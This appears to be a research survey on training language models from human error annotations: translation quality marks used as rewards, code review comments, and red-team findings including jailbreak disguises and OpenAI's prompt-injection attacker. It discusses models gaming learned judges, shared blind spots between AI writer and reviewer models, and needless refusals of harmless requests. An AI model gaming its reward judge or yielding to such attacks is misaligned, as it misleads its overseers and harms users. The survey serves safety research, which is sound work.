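Using the MQM penalties as rewards did not improve the model beyond fine-tuning. Freitag and colleagues chose those weights to rank systems reliably, so there was little reason to expect them to make good rewards too. Ramos and colleagues conclude that rewards should change gradually from one severity to the next, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the scale from −1 to −8 is just as gradual and didn't help either. With only one model and one language pair tested, it's hard to conclude more than that the choice of reward values matters a lot.

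With the preferred scale, token-level rewards beat sentence-level ones on most automatic metrics. On English-to-German texts from WMT 2024, Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, scored 72.2 on COMET after fine-tuning, 72.7 with sentence-level rewards and 74.7 with token-level rewards. The gain was smaller for NLLB and smaller still for Gemma 2, a general language model. COMET isn't an independent check, because it is related to xCOMET, which supplied the rewards. BLEU, which uses no learned judge, also rose for all three models. But in the French experiments chrF fell by about 7 points while BLEU rose slightly, and the suggestion that token-level training gives less weight to characters doesn't really explain why.

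Human evaluation gave a more mixed result. Two professional translators scored German translations of 200 older WMT texts from 0 to 100. On average, NLLB got 59.4 after fine-tuning, 62.2 after reinforcement learning with sentence-level rewards and 61.5 with token-level rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore helped, but token-level rewards did no better than sentence-level ones, although COMET had scored the token-level version a full point higher on the same test set. Training on preference pairs ranked by xCOMET gave 56.4, which was worse than fine-tuning.

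In a second test, on Tower's translations of WMT 2024 texts, token-level rewards scored 82.6, a lead of 2.3 points, and the lead was largest for long texts. That fits the argument about sparsity, since a single score carries less information per word as a text gets longer. The case for token-level rewards is thus reasonable for paragraphs but weak for short sentences. They are also slow to compute, as xCOMET needs about 0.08 seconds per token, some 400 times as long as BLEU.

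### Several judges at once in TranslateGemma

Google has since used both kinds of judge together on a much larger scale. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, all made from Gemma 3. Google first fine-tuned the models on translations written by people or by Gemini, its larger commercial model, and then applied reinforcement learning.

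MetricX already shaped the fine-tuning. For each chosen source text, Gemini wrote 128 translations and the 2024 version of MetricX picked the best ones for the models to imitate. Reinforcement learning then used five sources of reward:

- MetricX again, scoring each translation without a reference.
- An AutoMQM judge, which the team had trained on WMT's MQM marks from 2020 to 2023.
- chrF, comparing the translation with one of the selected Gemini translations.
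- A prompted language model that marked passages a native speaker wouldn't have written.
- A general reward model for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

AutoMQM and the check for natural wording mark spans, while the others score the whole output. The algorithm first computes an advantage from the whole-output scores and assigns it to every token. It then adds the token-level advantages from the marked spans and rescales the totals across the batch. Suppose a version of the sentence about the order does somewhat better than expected overall, for an advantage of +1, and AutoMQM marks the same errors as the annotator. If each marked token gets its MQM penalty, "Please" and "ask" total 1 − 5 = −4, "situation" totals 1 − 1 = 0, and all other tokens stay at +1. These totals, before rescaling, would train the model to avoid "Please ask" while keeping most of the sentence.

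The training clearly improved translation by automatic measures. Over 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and every pair improved. COMET, which wasn't among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma had a MetricX penalty of 3.60, better than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Professional translators then annotated translations of WMT25 texts in ten language pairs. These are the MQM penalties, where lower is better:

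| | Gemma 3, 27 billion | TranslateGemma, 27 billion | TranslateGemma, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
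| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The large model got better in seven language pairs, stayed level in the two with German as the target, and got worse from Japanese to English. Google's team traced that decline to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. On average, the penalty fell by about 9%, compared with 24% when measured by MetricX. The texts and most of the languages were different, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But for English to German, the MetricX score improved by 27% while the translators saw no improvement.

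The 12-billion model casts more doubt on the automatic scores. MetricX rated it above the original 27-billion model, but the translators found it worse in seven of the ten pairs, equal in one and better in two. The report calls it "competitive", which seems generous. Automatic judges tend to overrate models trained against them, and that may have happened here. However, the report gives no scores for the models after fine-tuning alone, so readers can't tell how much of the gains or losses came from reinforcement learning.

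### Translations unlike the ones the judge learned from

A judge is most reliable on the sort of text that its annotators rated. If it occasionally overrates an odd translation, this does little harm in an evaluation, but in reinforcement learning the model will write more translations of that sort because they earn high rewards.

Output in the wrong language is a good test, since it was rare in earlier WMT data. Lavie and colleagues checked how well judges at WMT25 could pick out disastrous translations, defined as those that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. They chose the best possible cut-off for each judge afterwards. For Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had produced standard Arabic instead, MetricX-25 reached an F1 of 77, almost the same as the 76 of a control judge that had no access to the translation. The second human reached 98. For Serbian, where some systems had used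 the wrong alphabet, MetricX-25 scored 49, GPT-4.1 without special training scored 74, and the human scored 86.

In the TranslateGemma results for English to Serbian, MetricX and the translators disagreed. MetricX gave the 12-billion-parameter model a penalty of 2.68, better than the original 27-billion-parameter model's 3.75, but the translators gave it 15.8, worse than the original's 10.4. The alphabet may explain the difference. The translators were judging Serbian in Cyrillic, but TranslateGemma was trained with the 2024 version of MetricX, and nothing in that version's input directly showed which alphabet the task required. Juraska and colleagues added the target language to the input only in the 2025 version. Google's team doesn't say what went wrong, so this explanation is only a guess.

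Training can improve translation even in languages that have no expert annotations. WMT has no MQM data for Marathi or Swahili, yet the large TranslateGemma improved in both, and its penalty for Marathi fell by about a third, the largest relative drop among the ten language pairs. Either the judges applied what they had learned from other languages, or most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. But judges based on language models generally agree less with humans for languages with little data, as Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scalar Scores*.

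Sindhujan and colleagues address this by collecting a cheaper kind of annotation. Three people scored each of 5,000 translations from English into Malayalam, a language of southern India, and added a short remark, such as a note that the words "to travel AC and first class" were missing. Language models larger than the judge expanded these remarks into full descriptions of the errors. The judge itself was then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for predicting a score close to the human average, naming the same types of error and giving a similar description. With at most 4 billion parameters, it did better than larger language models and the leading learned metrics. But in these experiments its prompt included the annotators' remarks, which won't be available when a judge has to rate new translations during a model's training.

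Good human translations can also be unfamiliar to a judge. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted a language model to look for errors of fluency, accuracy and consistency in separate passes. Among the entries to WMT's 2026 contest, it gave an average rank of 1.3 to machine translations that people had corrected and 13.3 to translations that people had written from scratch, which put the latter well behind several machine translation systems. The two averages cover partly different languages, but for Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, which had both kinds of translation, the corrected translations ranked 1st and those written from scratch ranked 15th.

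Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may simply have been more polished, or that the judge may accept text that follows the structure of the source, as corrected machine output does, and penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. They wrote before WMT had released its human annotations and left the question open. If the second explanation is right, a model trained with this judge would learn to translate more literally and would score higher for doing so.

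## Training on code review comments

WMT has to commission its error annotations, but software teams produce similar records during their ordinary work. Colleagues review each proposed change to a shared program and decide whether to merge it into the main version. If they object to something, the author revises the code and submits it again. Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, treat the merge decision as the core of the process because it determines what goes into the program.

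Reviewers write comments to get a particular change into acceptable shape, not to measure how good its author is. A reviewer who has found enough faults to send the change back has little reason to list the rest.

### From one review to three kinds of model

Researchers turn a review into a triple of the submitted code, the comment and the author's revised code. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the submitted code declares a variable inside a loop. The reviewer asks "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?", and the revised code declares the variable before the loop.

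This triple could train three models. A model that writes reviews would get the submitted code and learn to produce the reviewer's question. A model that revises code in response to reviews would get the code and the question, and learn to produce the revised code. A model that writes code would get a description of the task and learn to put the declaration before the loop from the start. It could learn this by imitating the revised version or by training on the two versions as a preference pair. The two versions differ mainly where the reviewer objected, much like the pairs that worked well for CH-Wang and colleagues.

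*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) divides research on automated review into three tasks: deciding whether a change needs a comment, writing the comment, and making the change it asks for. Writing new code isn't one of them, so the available evidence is mostly about models that review or revise code. Much of this evidence comes from one public collection of about 176,600 triples from projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code.

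### Why comments are weaker labels than error spans

Unlike MQM marks, review comments don't come with a severity, so ordinary fine-tuning gives them all the same weight. Lin and colleagues reprint one comment warning that a missing check will crash the program and another saying that a full stop would look better than a semicolon.

Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, examined how much of the public collection is fit for training. They drew 383 random pairs of a code change and its comment. Two researchers then judged whether each comment was something a model could act on and could reasonably have written after seeing only that change. They rejected 184 pairs, or 48%, for these reasons:

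| Problem with the comment | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Asks for an explanation without suggesting a change | 56 |
| Depends on knowledge that the displayed code doesn't provide | 44 |
| Describes or acknowledges something without calling for action | 32 |
| Too vague or incomplete to act on | 20 |
| Concerns code elsewhere in the same file | 14 |
| Other | 18 |

The 48% applies to one use of the data. A comment about code elsewhere in the file may be sound, and a model that could read the whole project might learn a lot from it. Lin and colleagues also found, when they tried to separate suggestions from doubts, that some questions are polite objections. But a model that sees only a few changed lines can't work out why the reviewer objected, so training teaches it to guess. Context helped in an early 2025 study by Cihan and colleagues, where GPT-4o judged 68.5% of programs correctly with a description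 of what the code should do and did worse without one.

The revised code can also be misleading. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) shows cases in which the code author's next changes apparently had nothing to do with the reviewer's comment. A model trained on such examples to implement review comments learns to make changes other than the ones requested.

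Lines that reviewers didn't comment on may also have problems. Lin and colleagues had 100 comments from an existing review model checked by hand. Of these, 42 gave the author something useful to act on, but only 20 of the 42 made the same point as the human reviewer. The other 22 made useful points that were missing from the recorded human comment. A trainer who treats the human comment as the only right answer would count all 22 as mistakes.

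### Filtering, rewriting and weighting the comments

The obvious remedy is to have a language model remove the bad pairs. Centellas and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, and found the results only modestly better than chance. When its prompt described the common defects, GPT-4o-mini kept 101 of the 383 pairs, and 81% of those were sound, compared with 52% of the whole sample. It also discarded 59% of the sound pairs. This loss seems less serious than the researchers suggest, because their collection has 117,739 training pairs and a filter this strict would still leave about 31,000. The loss would be a problem if the filter removed the most valuable kinds of comment.

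Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, removed only 3% of the comments as irrelevant to the code. In one version of the data, a language model rewrote all the remaining comments. In another, it left the better 54% unchanged and rewrote the rest. They trained a model on each version and measured how closely its comments matched the reference comments using BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. The score was 7.71 with the original comments, 11.26 with the fully rewritten ones and 11.05 with the mixture.

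Most of that gain may come from rewritten comments being easier to predict, since the researchers seem to have tested each model against reference comments from its own version of the data. In the fully rewritten version, 74% of comments begin with "consider", and the researchers acknowledge that this repetition probably inflated the score. The mixture has far fewer such openings, and the model trained on it scored almost as well, but text from a language model is likely to be more regular in other ways too.

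Rewriting can also add claims the reviewer never made. One reviewer asked the author to check a change again because it looked incorrect, without saying why. The rewritten comment names a specific function argument as the source of concern. This may be a good guess, but the language model made it, and the data now presents it as an expert's opinion. A better test is whether the comments help someone fix the code. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025), the team's first report on the project, says that rewritten comments led to more accurate revisions.

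Lin and colleagues left the comments unchanged but multiplied the fine-tuning loss for each one by a weight that grows with the reviewer's share of past changes or past reviews in the project. Their comparison of 88 comments from very experienced reviewers with 88 from newcomers offers some support for this weighting. The experienced reviewers gave reasons more often, by 34 percentage points, and found more serious faults.

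The researchers trained 12 models with different weightings. On average, the number of useful comments rose from 42 to about 48 out of 100, though one model fell to 37. The best results came from different models, with useful comments rising to 54, suggestions with a concrete solution rising from 27 to 42, and comments about functional faults rising by 129%. Agreement with the human reviewer hardly changed, ranging from 17 to 23 compared with 20 before. Weighting by experience probably helps a little, mainly by teaching the model to raise better points of its own.

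### CoRAL: rewarding comments that lead to the right fix

If good comments come in many wordings, imitation is a poor way to learn them. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues therefore built CoRAL, which fine-tunes a model on human comments and then improves it by reinforcement learning. The model is CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model for code. It reads a change and writes a comment, and the comment earns a reward. The researchers tried three:

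- The similarity in meaning between the comment and the human one, according to a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them.
- The loss of a second model, which measures how improbable the author's actual revision seems to that model after it has read the comment. A lower loss earns a higher reward.
- The similarity between the second model's revision and the author's, measured by CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU for code.

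Training maximises

reward − λ × drift

where drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets how much that matters. Without this penalty, the model might discover meaningless text that happens to score well. The results on the test set were as follows:

| Reward | Before | After | Median BLEU against human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | | | 7.05 |
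| Similarity to the human comment | 0.18 | 0.29 | 7.68 |
| Loss of the second model (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 7.31 |
| Similarity of the revised code | 0.77 | 0.84 | 8.67 |

The loss-based reward had almost no effect. The paper argues that small changes in loss can matter, but it doesn't show that this one did. The reward for similar code worked best. It also brought the comments closest in wording to the human ones, although it didn't measure that similarity. The author's revised code evidently contains a good deal of information about what the reviewer wanted, and a trainer who keeps only the comments loses it.

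The evidence that the comments are more useful is weaker. OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as judge, preferred CoRAL's comments to those of the fine-tuned model in 70% of 1,000 pairs and preferred the fine-tuned model's in 25%. A person checked 100 pairs and agreed with o3-mini on 76. This is decent support for the judge, but it doesn't replace asking programmers to work with the comments. The rise in CrystalBLEU from 0.77 to 0.84 concerns the code that results from the comments. But the same second model that supplied the rewards also produced the revisions for this measurement, and CrystalBLEU compares text without running the program, so a revision could closely match the code author's and still crash.

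### A company's own comments

Begolli, Aksoy and Neider (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*, had access to something cleaner than GitHub: reviews by experienced engineers at Lovion, a German software company that works in the language C#. They translated the company's German comments into English by machine, combined about 3,400 of them with some 15,700 public ones on C# code, and fine-tuned three models. Six engineers then rated the models' comments on 20 changes from 1 to 5, for how informative and how relevant they were. These are the BLEU scores and the averages of the two ratings:

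| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer, built for code review | 5.32 | 9.08 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama, built for code | 5.58 | 8.08 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a general reasoning model | 3.45 | 8.12 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

BLEU rose for all three models, but the engineers saw a clear improvement only in CodeLlama. Before training on reviews, the general model had the lowest BLEU score but the highest rating, and training lowered that rating. Begolli and colleagues think the model lost some of its ability to reason and explain. They also suspect that CodeReviewer's high BLEU score came partly from learning to use emojis, which were common in the training data. With only 20 changes, the smaller differences in rating could be chance. Still, the pattern resembles what happened in translation, where a strong model gained little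 from imitating old corrections. Human reviewers' comments scored higher than those of any model.

The researchers also trained CodeReviewer to revise code in response to comments, but it did this worse than the original version, perhaps because the C# data were too few and too uniform. It did get better at deciding whether a change needs a comment. For that task, they used code that drew no comment in the final version of a change as examples of code that needs none. Such code usually contained smaller and more stable edits, which they consider an advantage because it made the examples less noisy. But the model may have partly learned to treat small changes as needing no comment, and small changes can contain serious bugs.

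### Critics trained on inserted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI avoided the problem of silent reviewers by paying people to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. It used the bugs and descriptions to train a critic, a model that writes critiques of code. Because the people who inserted a bug knew where it was, they could tell when a critique had missed it. The critic's developers, McAleese and colleagues, found that people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, though it also reported some bugs that didn't exist. One weakness of the method is that the bugs people think to insert may not be the ones that models make.

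General models can now review code from a prompt, and recent studies mostly test them that way. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python programs and collected 110 faulty ones that were hard to catch because they passed the tests the model could see and failed only hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, a reviewer from another company, caught 10.7% of these in one reading and 30.0% in eight, and wrongly objected to 16.0% of correct programs.

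When Dong added a sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs in one reading instead of 10, although it probably also objected to correct code more often. Reviewers from three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. For 44 of these, two AI raters concluded that the task description did not settle what the program should do. Even a reviewer trained on perfect examples couldn't find a fault that depends on an unstated requirement.

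### When the writer and the reviewer learn from the same comments

Suppose a company trains both its code-writing model and its reviewing model on comments by the same engineers, who never object when a program waits forever for a server that doesn't answer. The comments don't teach the writing model to set a time limit, and they teach the reviewing model to accept code without one. The reviewing model then approves code with this fault, and the approval makes it look as though someone had checked for it.

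A reviewer's average score would not show whether it tends to miss the same faults that the writer makes. If the writer puts a fault into 10 of every 100 changes and the reviewer misses 30% of faults in general, about 3 faulty changes should get through. But if the reviewer mostly misses the kinds of faults this writer makes, the number could approach 10. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about writers and reviewers from one model family, which share much of their training. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with AI agents, acknowledges the risk. Programmers worry about it too. *Quo Vadis, Code Review* (2025) quotes one who said "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it."

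Training the writer and reviewer on the same comments would plausibly add to the problem, but nobody seems to have measured it. Measuring it would require comparing them with a comparable pair whose two models were trained on different comments. Researchers have, however, measured whether a model reviews its own code worse than another model does, with mixed results.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 programming problems and then review and correct each other's solutions and their own, without running them. These are the shares of problems solved:

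| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 could clearly detect some of its own mistakes, since it repaired 21 of its 33 failed solutions. Claude repaired 26 of them. Each reviewer repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failed solutions, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working ones. The better programmer was the better reviewer here, and that mattered more than whether the reviewer had written the code, although the experiment can't separate the two effects because the models differed so much in ability.

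Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, found further signs of shared blind spots, using 30 documents and programs by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors in total. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more than reviews by different models. But the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. On the 10 programs, Claude reviewing its own work scored best. Claude had also planted the errors on instruction, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes it makes without noticing. The study is small and some of its records can't be verified, as Song admits.

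Dong's comparison shows how easily such results can reverse. A stronger model from the writer's company caught 26.4 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra did. This may reflect a blind spot, or the model may just have been less likely to block any program, since it objected to only 3.3% of correct ones. When Dong counted every concern the reviewers raised, including minor ones, that model caught more faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra, 59.1% against 34.5%, but also raised more false alarms.

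Models' leniency towards their own code is a separate problem, and probably easier to fix. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated code as more correct, and approved insecure code more often, when the prompt presented it as their own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models mostly can't pick out their own code. Starting a new session and not naming the author should therefore remove much of this bias, but it wouldn't help the reviewer find faults it never learned to recognise.

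Models sometimes write code with faults that they would recognise in review. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review the security of 89 programs they had written themselves, all with proven security holes. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. This figure would be more informative with the rate of false alarms on safe code, but it suggests that models often fail to use what they know while writing. Training the writing and reviewing models on the same review comments would do the most harm in the remaining cases, where neither model has learned that anything is wrong.

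## Training on red-team findings

A red-team record often contains a conversation and somebody's judgement that the assistant's reply was harmful, but no example of what the assistant should have written. The developer has to supply that example, and the result of training depends partly on how good it is. In code review, by contrast, the author usually submits a revised version after a reviewer objects, so a model can learn from both the objection and the revision.

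### From a harmful reply to a training example

Suppose a tester gets an assistant to write a message bullying a classmate, and a reviewer confirms that the reply breaks the developer's rules. The simplest way to use this finding is to write a corrected reply and fine-tune the assistant on it. The corrected reply might decline to insult the classmate and offer to help settle the quarrel.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, automated these steps. One model proposes requests, a target model answers them, and an automatic check marks each answer as acceptable or not. The researchers use these verdicts to train the proposing model to find requests that cause failures. They then use a specially written prompt to get better answers to such requests from the target model, and fine-tune the model on its own improved answers.

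A developer can also pair the harmful reply with a better one and train on the preference, either directly with DPO or indirectly through a judge. Nobody has to write the better reply if the assistant offers two and the tester picks the worse one, as in Anthropic's red-teaming. But this choice only ranks the two replies, which may both be harmful or both be harmless.

Developers can also use the finding to train a safety classifier, a separate model that reads conversations and blocks harmful ones. The request and reply become a training example labelled "harmful", and the assistant itself doesn't change. The classifier also needs harmless examples, and the most useful resemble the harmful ones, such as a message from a pupil who quotes the same insults and asks how to report them.

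### Anthropic's attacks from 2022

Ganguli and colleagues collected their 38,961 attacks both to make models safer and to measure how safe they were. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on a language model with 52 billion parameters whose only protection was a prompt containing 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Anthropic trained its scoring model for harmlessness on the attackers' choices between this model's replies.

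Anthropic then used the scoring model to protect two other kinds of assistant. The first used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model wrote 16 replies and the attacker saw only the two the scoring model rated least harmful. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, using the scores as rewards. For comparison, Anthropic also included a plain model with one example conversation in its prompt. Anthropic made each of the four kinds in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), and the attackers didn't know which one they were talking to.

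Ganguli and colleagues measured the outcome using the attackers' own ratings and a scoring model's ratings. On both measures, the 14-example prompt made no visible difference and rejection sampling made a model hardest to attack. Model size had no clear effect on the attackers' ratings. By the scoring model's ratings, however, the reinforcement-learning models became harder to attack as they grew, until the largest was level with rejection sampling. The paper's abstract presents this trend as a main finding without mentioning that it is absent from the attackers' ratings.

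The trend is hard to interpret because the scoring model also supplied the reward in training, as MetricX did for TranslateGemma. Larger models may have become less harmful, or they may only have become better at earning high scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that models trained to maximise harmlessness should do well on this measure by design.

The attackers' ratings are too noisy to rule out a real improvement. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, and their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

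An evasive reply also scores as safe on both measures. Ganguli and colleagues believe that rejection sampling may have done so well because its replies tended to be evasive. The way they collected preferences may have contributed to this evasiveness. Attackers rated only about 35% of attacks as successful, so many of their choices were probably between two acceptable replies. An attacker who has to call one of them more harmful may well pick the less cautious one.

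The result for the prompt is more useful today. Anthropic had earlier found that the 14 examples made its models less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts, but the examples showed no such benefit against people who could adapt their attacks. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial. If so, a good score on a fixed list is weak evidence of how a model holds up against someone trying to break it.

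The collection also lacked a type of attack that Anthropic's staff had informally found to be successful. None of the recorded attacks asked for harmful programs, although the models' training data included a lot of code.

### What training on attack records gains

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared seven sets of red-team data by fine-tuning the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each. They used 3,000 harmful requests from each set, paired with safe replies. They then tested the models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Three language-technology professionals rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness without knowing which model had written them. The attack success rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

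This rate fell from 0.16 before training to between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the data. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same models, the rate fell from 0.19 to between 0.01 and 0.09. So the reduction is large and doesn't depend on an automatic judge.

It does depend on the kind of attack. Wu and colleagues also tested requests that they had disguised with jailbreaks, which are ways of rewording a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. They applied one disguise, here called A, to requests from a collection named XSTest, and another, B, to requests from AdvBench. These are the attack success rates according to the human raters for three of the seven training sets:

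| Training data | HarmBench | XSTest with disguise A | AdvBench with disguise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Anthropic's attacks from 2022 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| WildBreak, built around jailbreaks | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| TRIDENT, generated by a language model | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

WildBreak gave the weakest protection of all seven sets on HarmBench and the strongest against disguise A. Training on Anthropic's attacks halved the rate on HarmBench but did not help against disguise A, possibly because the attackers of 2022 rarely used such disguises.

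The quality of the replies may also matter. Four of the sets contained only requests, so Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write safe replies for them, as they did for their own data. Anthropic's set already included replies from its old models. Llama refused slightly fewer of the HarmBench requests after training on this set, while most of the other sets made it refuse more. Anthropic's requests might have been more useful with newly written replies.

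Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the gain in safety came with more needless refusals. Researchers created XSTest to detect such refusals, but Wu and colleagues used it as a source of harmful requests. A model that refused nearly everything would have done very well. Training did make the models more helpful, but they started from a raw language model that often repeated the question or wrote something unrelated. An assistant that already gives good answers could lose more helpfulness from the same training.

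*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects some of a model's attention heads (components that carry information between words) and adjusts how strongly they act. It rejected 96.58% of attacks and let 97.68% of benign requests through, but its rate of needless refusals in a test for over-refusal was 10.08%. That test presumably used harmless requests that look suspicious, where users are most likely to notice needless refusals.

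AI companies publish fewer figures on how often their systems refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It also warns that the separate cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

### A general rule or only the recorded cases

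Fine-tuning on the bullying example makes the model more likely to decline that request, but the example doesn't show why it should. The reason could be that the message would hurt somebody, that the request contained insults, or that it mentioned a classmate. Learning the wrong reason can cause both missed attacks and needless refusals. If the model learns to refuse because of the insults, for example, it will still write a cruel message when the user asks politely, and it will refuse to help a pupil who quotes insults to report them.

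Wu and colleagues tested how far the lesson carries by training on the same harmful requests in different disguises. One version of the data used only disguise A, another used only a third disguise, C, and the last used a mixture of six that included all three. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and the last two columns show results on two public collections of jailbreaks:

| Training data | Disguise A | Disguise B | DAN | JailbreakV |
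|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Disguise A only | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Disguise C only | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mixture of six | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Training on A protected the model against A even on requests from a different collection, so the model had learned more than specific forbidden sentences. The training did not help against B, and the small rise there may be chance. But the same model improved on DAN and JailbreakV, and training on C helped against both A and B. Wu and colleagues think protection carries over between jailbreaks that resemble one another. The low figures for the mixture are weaker evidence of a general rule, since the mixture contained examples of A and B.

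Safety training seems to carry over to new topics better than to new ways of disguising harmful requests. Wu and colleagues trained one model on requests from only two of 14 categories of harm, violent and non-violent crime. It became safer in the other 12 as well, though less so than a model trained on all 14. When a language model rewrote the training requests in simpler vocabulary but kept their harmful aims, training on them no longer lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench, although it still helped on other tests.

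*AttentionSwitch* reports evidence to the contrary. A version of its defence trained only on undisguised harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks, almost the same as the 96.58% rejected by a version trained on three families of attack. Their rates of needless refusal were also similar (10.32% and 10.08%). Training on a single family of human-written jailbreaks gave the highest rejection rate, 98.32%, with 11.12% needless refusals.

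The two results may be compatible. Wu and colleagues were teaching a raw language model to refuse with only 3,000 examples. A method that adjusts existing attention heads may mostly strengthen a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the model has already learned, in which case the training examples wouldn't need to cover every disguise. If so, red-team findings should generalize better in a model that already has good safety training, but a fair test would require applying both methods to the same model.

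Safety classifiers have had more trouble with unfamiliar attacks. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that each specialised classifier was weak against particular kinds of attack. At a setting strict enough to catch 95% of attacks, the best of them, PolyGuard, flagged more than 64% of safe prompts on every test. The paper's method learns only from safe text and flags whatever looks unusual. On one collection of direct attacks, this cut the false alarm rate to 15.8%, though the method still had difficulty with subtle attacks.

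*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that read images as well as text. A detector adapted on labelled conversations worked reasonably well on some types of attack and much worse on some new ones. Both papers promote methods that need no labelled attacks, which created an incentive to look for such weaknesses, but the failures they report are large.

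OpenAI has trained on red-team findings on a far bigger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer that specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted to make a model act against the wishes of its user or developer. GPT-Red learned by attacking a group of models that were training to resist it. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

One class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the new model. On simulated tasks that OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI says it tested for needless refusals and found ordinary abilities unaffected, but gives no figures for either.

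The 0.05% figure was measured on tasks that were new to the model, but with the same attacker it had trained against. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows a rough comparison with attacks from other sources. OpenAI's previous model resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On 1,810 attacks from a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold drop.

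OpenAI's figure is an average over single attacks, while Gray Swan's is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Despite this difference, the improvement against outside attacks looks real but considerably smaller than the improvement against OpenAI's own attacker. One would expect this if the model had learned something general about resisting attacks as well as some lessons specific to OpenAI's attacker.

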